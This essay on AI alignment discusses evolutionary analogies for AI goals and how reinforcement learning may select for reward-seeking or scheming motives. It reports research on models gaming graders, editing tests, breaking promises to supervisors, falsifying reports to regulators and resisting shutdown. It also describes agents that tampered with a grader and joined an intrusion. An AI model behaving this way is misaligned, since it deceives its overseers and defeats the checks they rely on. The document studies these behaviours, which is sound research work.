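In September 2023, Anthropic published a policy in which it committed to pausing development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place. It dropped that commitment in version 3.0, on 24 February 2026. Anthropic argues in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that if one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". This is essentially the dilemma in Han and colleagues' model.

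However, Anthropic added that this situation "has not yet arisen". It was responding to competition it expected, and no rival had displaced it by being less careful. In the Price equation, such a change belongs in the transmission term, because a member of the population altered its own behaviour. With so few leading developers, and so few failures among them, much of the change in the industry's level of caution may happen this way.

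Anthropic (2026) also gave reasons other than competition in its announcement. It wrote that its tests often couldn't establish whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, that governments had been slow to act, and that one company might be unable to provide the strongest safeguards alone. An executive put more emphasis on rivals, telling TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", Semafor reported.

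Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that a footnote in the earlier policy already let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor reached the same danger threshold without equivalent ones. Version 3.0 also kept the safeguards already in place. The main change is that Anthropic used to promise strong future safeguards unless rivals fell short, and now promises weaker ones unless rivals do more or it has a clear lead.

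This resembles a third strategy that Han and colleagues tested, in which a developer starts safe and then copies its rival's last move. The strategy can hold back unsafe rivals in long races, but in short ones it does no better against them than always playing safe, because a developer that reacts one step late has already lost the prize.

Companies can also copy each other's caution. Eleven other companies have adopted similar frameworks since Anthropic published its first policy in September 2023, and California, New York and the European Union drew on these frameworks for regulation. Williams and Freund worry that companies will now copy Anthropic's retreat. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Mowshowitz describes outsiders who consider the change a broken promise and no longer trust any lab's safety commitments.

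On 30 November 2026 Anthropic voluntarily delayed the first stage of training its next model until at least January, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026). Its chief executive also proposed principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises one of them as a speed limit intended to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. Han and colleagues recommend this kind of rule for a short race, based on their model.

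Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company's shares jumped on the news. This is weak evidence that investors reward caution, since they might also have taken the delay as a sign of how powerful the model will be. A better test will be whether Anthropic loses customers to developers that don't slow down.

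## Does human evolution predict the goals of trained AI?

A second evolutionary analogy concerns how training shapes a single AI system, rather than how markets choose among finished ones. It compares training to evolution and the trained system to humans. Natural selection favoured ancestors who spread their genes, but it produced people who want sweet food, sex and status, and who use contraception. Similarly, training an AI to be helpful could produce an AI that wants something else. This argument doesn't require AI lineages to compete, so it could be right even if people keep full control over which systems get copied.

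### Organisms execute adaptations

In social animals, selection favours inclusive fitness, an organism's effect on the spread of its genes through its offspring and other relatives. But animals don't pursue inclusive fitness as a goal. Newly hatched sea turtles crawl towards the brightest part of the horizon, which on a dark beach is over the sea. On beaches with street lamps, many crawl inland and die. The evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides summed up such cases by saying that organisms execute adaptations and do not maximise fitness.

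The formula also describes people, although they understand reproduction far better than turtles do. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, noted in *Thou Art Godshatter* (2007) that brains make sex pleasurable whether or not it could produce a child. Sperm banks pay their donors, but if men mainly wanted to spread their genes, they would pay the banks to accept their donations, as Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares point out in *A lot of people want kids*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In *Humans aren’t fitness maximizers* (2022), Soares asks whether readers would agree to die if something else then used their atoms to spread their genes as effectively as possible, an offer few people would find tempting.

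### The "sharp left turn"

Evan Hubinger and colleagues gave the analogy its standard technical form in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). Training is a search for weights that score well on some objective. The resulting network may itself search, comparing possible plans and choosing among them by a standard of its own. Hubinger and colleagues called such a network a mesa-optimiser and gave humans as their example from nature. Different internal standards could produce the same scores in training, so good scores don't reveal which one a network has. The paper concluded that a trained system's goal can differ from its training objective, and discussed what would make this more likely.

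Soares (2022), in *A central AI alignment problem*, goes further, predicting that some AI will become able to master fields far from its training, such as physics, bioengineering and psychology, and that its good behaviour will fail to carry over at the same time. He calls this the "sharp left turn". Humans reached the Moon without generations of selection for rocket engineering, so their abilities extended far beyond the conditions in which they evolved. But when they became able to reason about fitness, they did not start eating and having sex to increase it, and they invented condoms.

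Soares imagines a company that trains an AI to let operators remove it from games, to avoid strip-mining in Minecraft and to answer moral questions correctly. The training works until the AI becomes much more capable. What it learned about judging evidence still applies in new situations, but it stops being willing to be shut down, because staying switched on helps with almost any goal.

His explanation for the difference doesn't depend on human evolution. Systems can learn the same lessons about thinking accurately from many kinds of task, so training pushes different systems towards similar skills, but no comparable force pushes them towards one set of goals. Yudkowsky makes a similar argument in a passage that Steven Byrnes quotes in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025). Training corrects false beliefs because they lead to failed predictions, whereas a strange goal causes no such failures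 if it happens to produce good behaviour throughout training.

That is a good reason to expect skills to transfer widely, but a weaker reason to expect good behaviour to collapse, because people can penalise an AI for bad conduct they notice. The argument holds only if the strange goal stays harmless wherever people check and matters a great deal elsewhere.

In their 2025 book, Yudkowsky and Soares turn this into a prediction of extinction. They expect AIs to care about kindness, at best, the way people care about genetic fitness. Such AIs would eventually invent things that are to kindness what birth control is to reproduction. Hubinger and colleagues had described this failure of training as a possibility, but Yudkowsky and Soares expect it to happen by default and to kill everyone.

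### Pope: evolution did not train brains directly

In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), Quintin Pope argues that human evolution is the wrong comparison for AI training, which is more like one person's learning. Evolution changed genomes, which influence how a brain learns and what it finds rewarding, but it did not directly adjust the thoughts and habits that each person learns. Gradient descent, by contrast, does adjust the weights that produce an AI's behaviour. Pope thinks that even the comparison with one person's learning is only somewhat informative.

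Pope also uses the two levels, genomes and lifetime learning, to explain why human abilities grew so suddenly. He assumes that a brain makes two updates a second, or about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, while evolution makes one. In other animals, he argues, death erases what each generation has learned, but humans began passing some of it on through culture. Even if only one ten-thousandth of what each generation learned survived, culture would accumulate information about 100,000 times faster than evolution.

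In Pope's view, this was a one-time gain from fixing an extremely wasteful process. AI developers put most of their computing power into one large training run, rather than running billions of steps of learning, deleting the result and slightly adjusting the learning rule. They often train new models from scratch, but each leading model uses much more computing power than the last, so reusing the earlier work would not produce a comparable jump.

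Pope also denies that modern life shows how a trained system behaves in an unfamiliar environment. Someone who grew up in prehistoric Africa and then moved to a modern city would show this, but people who grow up in cities learn from modern experiences throughout their lives. He therefore treats them as a new training run on different data, and finds it unsurprising that they develop different desires from their ancestors.

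To repeat what happened in human evolution, a developer would have to build an inner learner, reward it without regard to what people want, give it about a billion times as much optimisation as the outer process, and never intervene. Pope compares this to a car company that uses landmines as hubcaps. Other companies can avoid such explosions without learning anything general about why cars explode.

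He still thinks that AI could advance very quickly, either by speeding up AI research or by collecting its own training data, but he expects alignment methods to keep working. He lists eight of these methods and eleven recent advances in capability, and expects none of the advances to conflict catastrophically with any of the methods. He has not tested this forecast, but he recommends doing so. He worries more about AIs that repeatedly refine their own training data, since models get their values mostly from data.

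### Replies to Pope

Pope concludes that nobody should cite evolution when forecasting AI's pace, even as an illustration, because AI development lacks the mechanism behind the jump in human progress. Mowshowitz objects in *Response to Quintin Pope’s Evolution Provides No Evidence* that this standard would rule out most arguments from comparable cases. He has a point, because evolution could be a poor guide to how quickly AI will improve and still be useful evidence that selecting for an outcome need not produce a desire for it.

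Byrnes agrees with Pope that evolution is a poor analogy for AI training, but he thinks a better analogy is also worrying. He imagines a designer named Ev who creates humans 100,000 years ago and wants them to spread their genes. She writes their learning algorithm, gives them drives such as hunger and curiosity, and tests them in Africa. When she returns in 2025, she finds people drinking Coca-Cola, exploring video game worlds from their sofas and taking Ozempic to suppress the hunger she gave them. The drives correspond to the rewards that programmers choose, and lifetime learning corresponds to AI training, so the story avoids Pope's objection that evolution didn't train brains directly.

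In Byrnes's analogy, Ev left humans alone for 100,000 years, whereas developers can monitor an AI, inspect its network and retrain it. Byrnes accepts that this difference is important, but he doubts that tests before release can give much confidence, because an AI that keeps learning will discover options that nobody tested. He also doubts that people will stay closely involved at every step, as they mostly were when he wrote.

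Byrnes also disagrees that the human jump was a one-time event. People have roughly the same brains as their ancestors 100,000 years ago, but their abilities are still growing because they produce new ideas, judge which ones make sense and build on those. For Byrnes, the sharp left turn is the transition to AIs that can do this by themselves in any field. In January 2025 he thought it had not begun, and noted that AI had not yet proved a long-standing mathematical conjecture on its own. AI has since proved many. But software can check a mathematical proof, and Byrnes means an AI that could also judge ideas in law or philosophy, where no checker exists.

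### How closely do the processes match?

Learning within a lifetime resembles AI training more closely than evolution does, but neither is a close match:

| | Human evolution | Learning within a lifetime | AI training |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | Genes, which influence how brains grow and learn | Connections in one brain | Usually all of a network's weights |
| What drives the changes | How many descendants different variants leave | Innate rewards, such as sweetness, and prediction errors | Prediction errors and graders' scores |
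| Information in each step | A few bits per generation | Unknown, but Pope assumes two updates a second | An adjustment to each of billions of weights |
| Who inspects the result | Nobody | Parents, teachers and the learner | Developers, who can test and retrain the system |
| Does the environment change? | Yes, partly because humans change it | Yes, but learning continues | Developers choose the training data, but users bring new situations |

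In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, Yudkowsky and Soares put the information in the human genome at about 750 megabytes, much of it repetitive. The weights of Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from 2024, take up about 810 gigabytes at two bytes each, or roughly 1,000 times as much.

A reader replying to Byrnes argues that this favours the optimists, because developers can specify what they want in far more detail than a genome can. Language models learn from vast amounts of human writing, and some also train on explicit rules of conduct, whereas evolution gave humans only a few crude drives.

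Yudkowsky and Soares draw the opposite conclusion. A genome is too small to hold a complete guide to when lying is useful, so genes that made people really care about honesty were a simple way to make them seem trustworthy. A large network has room for an enormous number of conversational patterns, so it could learn to say what a friendly person would say without becoming friendly, just as it can imitate a drunk person without being drunk.

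Extra capacity lets a network learn either real concern for people or a convincing imitation of it, so the network's size doesn't determine which it learns. That depends on whether real concern is easier to learn through gradient descent. Human evolution provides little evidence about this because it worked under a much tighter limit on capacity.

### Cannell: evolution succeeded

Jacob Cannell (2023), in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, questions whether human evolution was a failure of alignment. Natural selection favours replication, and he estimates that humans have done more than 10,000 times as well at it as a typical great ape species. If growing intelligence usually led species to stop reproducing, he would expect to find traces of other civilisations that died out this way, but he knows of none. He acknowledges that we could not ask the question if our own ancestors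 had died out, but thinks that other species should still have left traces.

Commenters on Cannell's post reply that he is measuring the wrong thing. Selection within a species favours genes that become more common relative to their rivals, whether or not the species grows. For example, a sterilising segregation distorter can spread through a small population of mice until it dies out. By the commenters' standard, people who choose small families are failing even though there are eight billion humans.

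Another commenter objects that relative frequency also leads to absurd results, since a gene that cut a population from a million to ten would get a perfect score if all ten survivors carried it. Cannell replies that selection also acts between groups and species, and that his argument only requires that humans have not failed. His critics are right about how selection mostly works, but his measure is closer to what people want to know about AI, which is whether the overall result will be good for them.

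A better reason to doubt that his example is reassuring is that, until now, people have been unable to have biological children without passing on their genes, so human success has automatically benefited those genes. An AI's success need not benefit people in the same way. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a treatment that replaces all of a person's DNA with other molecules and prevents every illness. They think most parents would eventually want it for their children, which would end the genes' success.

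*The Evolution Argument Sucks*, a critique of the book's analogy, objects that this example confuses a gene with a molecule. Selection favours the spread of inherited traits, whatever substance carries them. Otherwise animals would fill their cells with spare copies of their DNA, which would take few resources. If the treated children still inherited their parents' traits and passed them on, little would be lost in evolutionary terms. This answers the DNA example but not the evidence from birth rates, which fell in the most industrialised regions from about three or four children per woman in 1950 to two or fewer in 2023.

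### Did selection ever favour one thing?

Kaj Sotala (2023), in *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target*, offers a different defence of human evolution. He imagines a breeder selecting for light colour among 100 moths. The breeder keeps all of the light moths, three quarters of the intermediate ones and half of the dark ones, which raises the share of the light gene variant from 60% to 67.5%. The light variant's fitness is about 1.4 times the dark variant's, but this only measures how strongly the breeder selected for lightness, which was the actual target.

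Sotala argues that human evolution likewise selected for particular traits, such as enjoying sex, wanting children and protecting them, and most people still have these traits. He also considers contraception a poor example. People limited family size through infanticide and neglect long before modern contraception. Foragers, for whom children are a burden, also have smaller families than farmers, for whom they are an asset. Small families in rich countries may come from the same evolved habit of weighing children against other things.

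On this view, trained systems tend to acquire the traits that training selects for. Sotala finds this encouraging because developers can keep selecting for the same trait, whereas natural selection can change direction, as it did when soot made dark moths harder to see. Even if Sotala is right, this may not be very reassuring, because developers don't always select for the trait they have in mind. When OpenAI trained GPT-4o partly on users' ratings, the model learned to please users, which was close to what the ratings rewarded but not what OpenAI wanted.

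### Turner: reward is not the goal

Alex Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that training which favours systems that get high rewards need not produce systems that want reward. Reward is a number that the training process uses to adjust the weights. When an agent gets a reward for putting rubbish in a bin, the adjustment strengthens whatever led it to do so, such as recognising rubbish and picking it up. The agent might later discover a button that delivers rewards, but training won't have strengthened any interest in pressing it. An agent that cares about collecting rubbish would have a reason to leave the button alone, because pressing it could change what the agent cares about.

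Turner cites evolution as a counterexample to the idea that selecting for something produces a system that wants it. Selecting for reward selects equally for anything that always accompanies reward. If the goal in every training task is the only red object, an agent that seeks red objects will score as well as one that seeks reward.

Turner's argument therefore partly supports Yudkowsky and Soares, even though he disagrees with them. He rejects the idea that an AI will automatically try to seize control of its reward, but his reasoning also implies that it may not want what the reward was meant to encourage. For example, an agent that has learned to seek red objects is harmless only until it meets a red object that isn't the goal. Turner concludes that developers should stop looking for an objective that is safe to maximise and focus on which habits of thought their training strengthens.

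According to *When is reward ever the optimization target*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern replied that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. Turner accepts that it can be the target for some of them. One algorithm, value iteration, calculates how much future reward can follow from every situation. If a drug on the other side of the world were rewarding enough, an agent using this algorithm would travel there to take it. Turner's essay mainly concerns policy-gradient methods, which adjust behaviour the agent has tried.

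In a later post under his online name, TurnTrout, Turner withdrew one of his arguments. He had thought that an agent could not learn to seek reward early in training because it would not yet know what reward was. But language models have already been trained on text about rewards when reinforcement learning begins, so it could strengthen thoughts about them. He now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022, though he still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning won't produce an AI that cares mainly about its reward signal. Researchers have begun to test this prediction on current models.

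Pope considers people's own learning a closer match to AI training than evolution is, but it gives mixed evidence about whether a trained AI would seek reward. Most people know that cocaine is rewarding and still don't want to take it, which fits Turner's account. Byrnes agrees with Turner about individuals but thinks cultures drift towards products that trigger innate rewards more directly, such as ice cream, social media and fentanyl. An AI that keeps inventing new options might drift similarly, even if it had no interest in reward at the start.

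### What one example can show

Human evolution shows that a process can select for an outcome and produce an intelligent being that wants other things. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* accepts this, Sotala says he has no objection to a weaker form of the argument from evolution, and Byrnes is happy to use evolution as an existence proof. So a developer would be mistaken to assume that a system wants something merely because training rewarded it.

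One example is very weak evidence of how often this happens. Suppose we considered every rate of mismatch from 0% to 100% equally likely before looking at any evidence. After observing one case, in which there was a mismatch, we would think there was a 95% chance that the rate was between about 16% and 99%. Even this wide range applies to AI only if evolution and AI training are comparable, which Pope disputes.

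Some parts of the analogy have more support than others. Turtles, moths and many other species execute adaptations, but humans are the only example supporting the claim that goals diverge from what training rewarded when abilities suddenly grow.

Instilling the goal of inclusive fitness in humans may also have been unusually hard. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* argues that a genome can't reliably specify such an abstract goal for an adult brain that doesn't yet exist, so evolution's failure to instil it is weak evidence about training a network directly. A language model already has some concept of kindness when developers begin to shape its behaviour, whereas prehistoric humans had no concept of inclusive fitness. But this difference doesn't explain everything, because our ancestors did know what grandchildren were, and having as many as possible still didn't become most people's overriding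 goal.

The same critique adds that broad comparisons become less useful as direct evidence accumulates. For example, reports from a war are a better guide to its casualties than the average of past wars. Soares does not accept tests of existing models as evidence of this kind, because he expects them to look reassuring until the sharp left turn happens. He admits that this is inconvenient, since sceptics may remain sceptical until it is too late. He could change his mind if AI passed certain levels of ability without a sharp left turn, but he does not say what those levels are and hopes to recognise them when he sees them. That makes it hard to tell whether the much more capable models of 2026 already count against his prediction.

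## Which motives does training select for in current models?

Turner predicted that ordinary reinforcement learning won't produce an AI that cares mainly about its reward signal. Watching a model during training can't show whether this is right, because a model motivated to help its users and one motivated to get a high score mostly do the same things. In 2026 researchers found a way to tell the two motives apart and applied it to saved versions of o3, an OpenAI model. They found that later versions sided more with their grader.

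Reinforcement learning selects among patterns of behaviour within one network, making those that lead to high scores more common. People choose the tasks and the graders, so this is selective breeding, although software does most of the scoring.

### Motives that score alike

Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, ask which motives would survive training. They use "motive" for any pattern in the network that favours actions predicted to bring about some result, even a tendency to close every bracket in code. A motive gains influence if the actions it favours cause training to strengthen it.

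Their main example is a coding agent whose reward is the number of tests its code passes plus a score from another model. Reward determines which motives have influence when the company releases the agent. Several very different motives could earn the maximum:

- The agent wants reward, or something closely tied to it, such as influence over how the released model behaves.
- The agent wants something that it can get only after release, such as as many paperclips as possible in the long run. It earns reward so that it will still be around to pursue this. Mallen and Shlegeris call such an agent a schemer.
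- The agent has many narrow motives, such as passing tests when there are tests and pleasing the scoring model when there isn't one, which add up to high-scoring behaviour.

An agent that wants a high score can do better in training than one that wants what the developer intended, unless the grader always rewards what the developer intended. For example, when a test is faulty, an agent that writes correct code can score lower than one that writes whatever passes.

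After release, these agents could behave very differently. Mallen and Shlegeris expect a schemer to seek power, because power helps with almost any long-term goal. They think a reward-seeker would probably keep doing whatever seems likely to score well, which makes it somewhat easier to control. The behaviour of an agent with many narrow motives depends on which motives it has.

Mallen and Shlegeris don't expect training to select the highest-scoring motive automatically. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* develops the point that training can reinforce only what a model tries. Many current models probably finish training without trying certain ways to cheat. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* describes a "rich-get-richer" effect that favors the tendencies a model has when training begins. Far more long-term goals lead to scheming than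 to reward-seeking, but a schemer has to spend time working out why reward is useful. A schemer that never needs to do anything except earn reward might also lose its original goal and become a reward-seeker. Nobody knows how to weigh these conflicting arguments, so they are more useful for listing possible motives than for predicting which one training will select.

Developers also select for motives when they test a model and decide whether to release or retrain it. In one proposed test, they credibly offer the model a high reward for doing something harmful. A reward-seeker accepts, even if it knows that the developers will then retrain it, while a competent schemer declines because it wants to be released. The test could therefore remove reward-seekers and leave schemers. Ofria had a similar problem with his digital organisms, but this version is worse because a schemer would understand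 the test.

### How faulty graders and varied tasks affect selection

A small calculation with the Price equation shows how a few faulty graders can make reward-seeking common. Suppose a model starts out seeking reward in 1% of its attempts, by working out what the grader will reward, and tries to do what its developers intended in the rest. Reward-seeking scores 1 on every task. The intended approach also scores 1, except on the 2% of tasks with faulty graders, where it scores 0. If each round of training scales the frequency of an approach in proportion to its average score, reward-seeking has a relative fitness of 1/0.98, or about 1.02, and would account for half of all attempts after about 227 rounds.

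If the developers repaired nine tenths of the faulty graders, reaching half would take about 2,300 rounds. Better graders slow the change but don't reverse it, because reward-seeking still doesn't score worse on any task. Real training is less regular, and it could resolve the conflict by changing the model's beliefs instead. Mallen and Shlegeris point out that an agent which loses reward for refusing to write a wrong answer might conclude that its developers want wrong answers. It would then stop writing them if the developers convinced it otherwise, whereas a reward-seeker would not.

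Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a more general framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. *Physics of RL*, which describes an earlier toy model, hypothesizes that more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge.

A simplified example shows why this might happen. A model makes 100,000 attempts, divided equally among several environments. In each environment, it tries a narrow trick that works only there in 10% of attempts, and it reasons about what the grader wants in 0.1%. Both succeed equally often. Early in training, before these frequencies have changed much, the numbers of attempts are:

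| Environments | Attempts using each narrow trick | Attempts using reasoning about the grader |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 100 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 100 |

With more environments, the model gets less practice at each trick, while every success with the general strategy of reasoning about the grader strengthens that strategy in all of them. If the model reasoned about the grader a tenth as often at the start, this strategy would match the tricks at 1,000 environments instead of 100. Similarly, in the toy model in *Physics of RL*, sufficiently varied training can make reward-seeking dominant even if it starts out very rare.

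Doing what the user wants is also a general strategy, and it gets reinforced in every environment with a sound grader. So variety in training environments is a reason to expect general motives to replace narrow tricks, but it doesn't by itself favor the bad general motive over the good one. Which of the two wins depends on how often the grader's scores fail to match the developers' intentions, and on which strategy the model uses more at the start of training.

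### Changing what o3 believed about its grader

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines reward-seeking by what a model would do if it had different beliefs about its grader. A reward-seeker should change its behaviour whenever it comes to believe that the grader wants something else, but a model that cares only about users should ignore the grader's preferences when they conflict with what users want.

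Stating the grader's preferences in a prompt doesn't work reliably, because models may suspect a test. One model chose the users' preference over the grader's because it reasoned that graders would reward this choice. Højmark and colleagues instead trained beliefs about these preferences into the models, using about 4,600 invented news articles, company memos and academic papers for each belief. The documents described what various parties wanted but never showed an AI acting on that information, so that the models would have no behaviour to imitate.

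They began with choices of coding style that have no right answer, such as single or double quotation marks. One copy of a model learned that OpenAI's grader rewards single quotes and that users prefer double quotes, and another copy learned the reverse. If R is the share of solutions that use single quotes, the measure of reward-seeking is:

R(grader wants single, users want double) − R(grader wants double, users want single)

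A positive gap means that the model tends to favour the grader's preference. The users are given an opposing preference because a helpful model that learned only about the grader's preference might assume that users share it.

Højmark and colleagues tested four versions of o3 from different stages of a capabilities-focused reinforcement learning run with no safety training. They used three style choices to measure how strongly the models preferred the grader over users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European Union law. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, the preference for the grader over each of the others grew between the earliest and latest versions. Preferences among the other three changed much less, so the later versions had not simply become more obedient to everyone. The increase was clear on short Python problems but small or uncertain on some of the longer tasks.

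They then replaced the style choices with honesty. In one test, the model must promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but can't finish its task without it. Some copies learned that the grader rewards finishing tasks by any means while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and others learned the reverse.

| What the model believed the grader rewards | Early version broke its promise | Late version broke its promise |
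|---|---|---|
| Finishing the task | 40% | 87% |
| Honesty | 24% | 9% |

The late version sided with the grader 87% of the time in one condition, compared with 40% for the early version, and 91% in the other, compared with 76%. The pattern was similar in a second test, in which the model could falsify reports to regulators.

The late version was already breaking its promise about 87% of the time before it saw any documents, so the belief that the grader rewards finishing tasks did not make an honest model dishonest. The belief that the grader rewards honesty caused the large change. A developer could take some comfort in how easily this belief improved the model's conduct, but the improvement might disappear if the model stopped believing it.

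### How reliable is the measurement?

To check their method, Højmark and colleagues trained three copies of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method usually identified whom each copy had been trained to please, but the copy trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader on three of the four sets of tasks. They think its training was too weak to overcome the original model's lean towards the grader. That is plausible, but it means a change in the gap during training is better evidence than the size of the gap in any one model.

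They also measured two models that Redwood Research had trained on coding tasks where cheating was possible. Both had learned to edit the tests instead of solving the problems, which is called reward hacking. On one style choice, the average gap in the grader's favour was 33 percentage points for the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 for the cheating version. For Kimi K2.5, the gap rose only from 2 points to 15, which fits Redwood's impression that this model had learned to cheat less thoroughly. The documents never mentioned the models' methods of cheating, so learning to cheat seems to have made them more attentive to graders in general.

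The evidence that reward-seeking grows during ordinary training still comes from one run of one model. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) reports no such effect when the same test was tried on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. This was a course project, and Højmark and colleagues had needed many attempts to get their own set-up right and had therefore warned that a negative result could mean only that the documents hadn't worked well. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that every developer's training has the effect seen in o3.

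### Cheating can spread, and so can good conduct

Selecting for one behaviour can also produce others, as when training chatbots for warmth made them less accurate. In 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found that models which learned to cheat on coding tasks also misbehaved in unrelated safety tests. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, cite the study as evidence that reward hacking could lead models to sabotage research. The effect can depend on context. Mallen and Shlegeris mention an Anthropic model that pursued reward hacking in coding tasks but behaved well in conversation, so testing it only as a chatbot would have missed the problem.

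If a monitor misses some kinds of cheating, penalising the cheating it catches will select for the kinds it can't detect. Hu and colleagues tried a different approach. When a monitor caught a model cheating, they confined what the model learned from that attempt to a separate set of weights, which they deleted after training. This also prevented some cheating that the monitors couldn't detect, presumably because the model stored both kinds of cheating in the same place. They tested the method only on small models with simple monitors.

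Developers can also permit cheating during training, which makes it weaker evidence about a model's character. This technique is called inoculation prompting. A model that exploits a faulty test with permission is still following instructions, so training doesn't reinforce disobedience along with the exploit. Højmark and colleagues describe inoculation prompting as a partial remedy that can still leave unwanted behaviour.

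Good conduct can spread in the same way. OpenAI used reinforcement learning on realistic conversations in areas such as health, education and law to reward traits including honesty, fairness and openness to correction. The resulting model did better than one given the same amount of other training on over 80% of more than 50 tests of alignment and beneficial behaviour. In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) reproduced the main results on a smaller open model, gpt-oss-20b, but found much weaker effects on other models. They suspect that their training data was not good enough for those models and that newer models have less room to improve.

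In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic reported that training an older Claude model to advise people on ethical dilemmas reduced the model's own misbehaviour to about zero on one test of fictional dilemmas. Training on cases that closely resembled the test improved results on that test but not in separate audits. Good behaviour therefore seems more likely to carry over to new situations if the model learns a general reason for it, rather than only how to behave in one kind of test.

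None of these results rules out reward-seeking as the explanation. A model that had only learned that graders reward honesty and fairness would probably also do better on most tests of those traits. Samyani and Jozdien found that their model was more robust to prompts telling it to adopt a bad persona, which is mildly encouraging. But to find out why such a model behaves well, someone would have to change its beliefs about its grader.

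### When finishing the task beats keeping a rule

o3 had to choose between finishing its task and keeping a promise. Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Alignment by Socialization*, model what selection does to such choices over many generations. A lineage of identical agents repeatedly faces the same dilemma, such as whether to send a confidential document that a user has requested. In each generation, the environment rewards either finishing the task or keeping the rule. Agents that made the rewarded choice leave m copies each, and the others leave none. If a share f of the agents finish the task, and the environment rewards this with probability p, the lineage's long-run growth rate is:

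p log(mf) + (1 − p) log(m(1 − f))

A lineage grows fastest in the long run when f, the share of its agents that finish the task, equals p, the probability that the environment rewards finishing it. Suppose the environment rewards finishing the task 80% of the time and each successful agent leaves two copies. A lineage in which 80% of agents finish the task then grows by about 21% per generation in the long run. If all of them finish it, the lineage dies out the first time the environment rewards keeping the rule instead, which happens after five generations on average. A single agent would do better by always finishing the task, since it would be rewarded 80% of the time instead of the 68% it would get by finishing 80% of the time, but the lineage grows faster in the long run if some of its agents keep the rule.

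If an automatic grader checks only whether the task is complete, p is 1, and selection favours agents that break the rule every time. Selection acts only on what the agents do, so this is true whatever goals the developers gave them.

The bet-hedging result depends on all the agents facing the same verdict in each generation. If each faced a separate verdict, always finishing the task would be best even when p is 80%. Reinforcement learning usually combines scores from many attempts before it changes the weights, which seems closer to separate verdicts. A rule that earns a reward in only a fifth of cases might then disappear from a model's behaviour rather than guide a fifth of its choices. Developers who want a model to keep a rule would need their graders to reward it in most of the situations where it should apply.

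Giving the agent a fixed penalty for breaking the rule doesn't solve the problem either, since a valuable enough task will outweigh the penalty. Brennan and colleagues find that an agent can instead learn people's preferences from experience, which they call socialisation. They also find that later training can undo this learning. Suppose an agent breaks a rule in proportion to how often breaking it was rewarded in the past, starting with one imaginary case on each side. After 100 cases in which keeping the rule was rewarded, it breaks the rule about 1% of the time. Ten further cases in which breaking the rule is rewarded, because only task completion counts, raise this to about 10%, and 100 raise it to 50%. An agent with 1,000 earlier cases would break the rule about 1% of the time after ten such cases and would need 1,000 to reach 50%.

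Neural networks don't keep such a tally, and forgetting would weaken the protection. Brennan and colleagues experimented only on small networks. Still, a company that teaches a model good conduct and then trains it for a long time on automatically graded tasks has reason to check whether the model still behaves well. An absolute prohibition would survive later training, but it would also persist if it turned out to be a mistake.

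Brennan and colleagues connect their model to an incident in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI gave about 1,200 AI agents cybersecurity tasks in isolated environments. About 700 of them later took part in an intrusion into Hugging Face's systems. Some agents refused to take part or held back. The agents succeeded if they captured a digital flag, but the intended route to it was closed for 30–40% of the targets. An independent investigation found that much of the activity was aimed at understanding, fooling or tampering with the grader. This looks like reward-seeking, but Brennan and colleagues acknowledge that the incident does not establish how the agents acquired their behaviour.

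### Reward-seeking in released models

The versions of o3 that Højmark and colleagues measured had received no safety training, so their scores don't apply directly to the o3 that the public used. The unmodified gpt-oss-120b is closer to a normal product, and its average lean of 33 points towards the grader suggests that a released model can be reward-seeking. The 2-point figure for Kimi K2.5 suggests that reward-seeking varies between models, although the invented documents were about OpenAI, which didn't develop Kimi.

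There is also indirect evidence from Anthropic's models, which Højmark and colleagues summarise. A monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity found signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, including cases where neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned one. Claude Fable 5 increasingly distinguished between environments that were easier and harder to exploit. When researchers suppressed its internal representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and its training reward fell. A model has to be aware of a grader before it can want to please it, but awareness alone doesn't show that it wants to.

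Safety training might reduce reward-seeking, or it might teach a model which kinds of good behaviour graders look for. Earlier work by some of the same researchers supports the second possibility. They found that alignment training carried over less well to new situations when the model was more aware of its graders. Measuring the same model just before and just after its safety training would test this directly.

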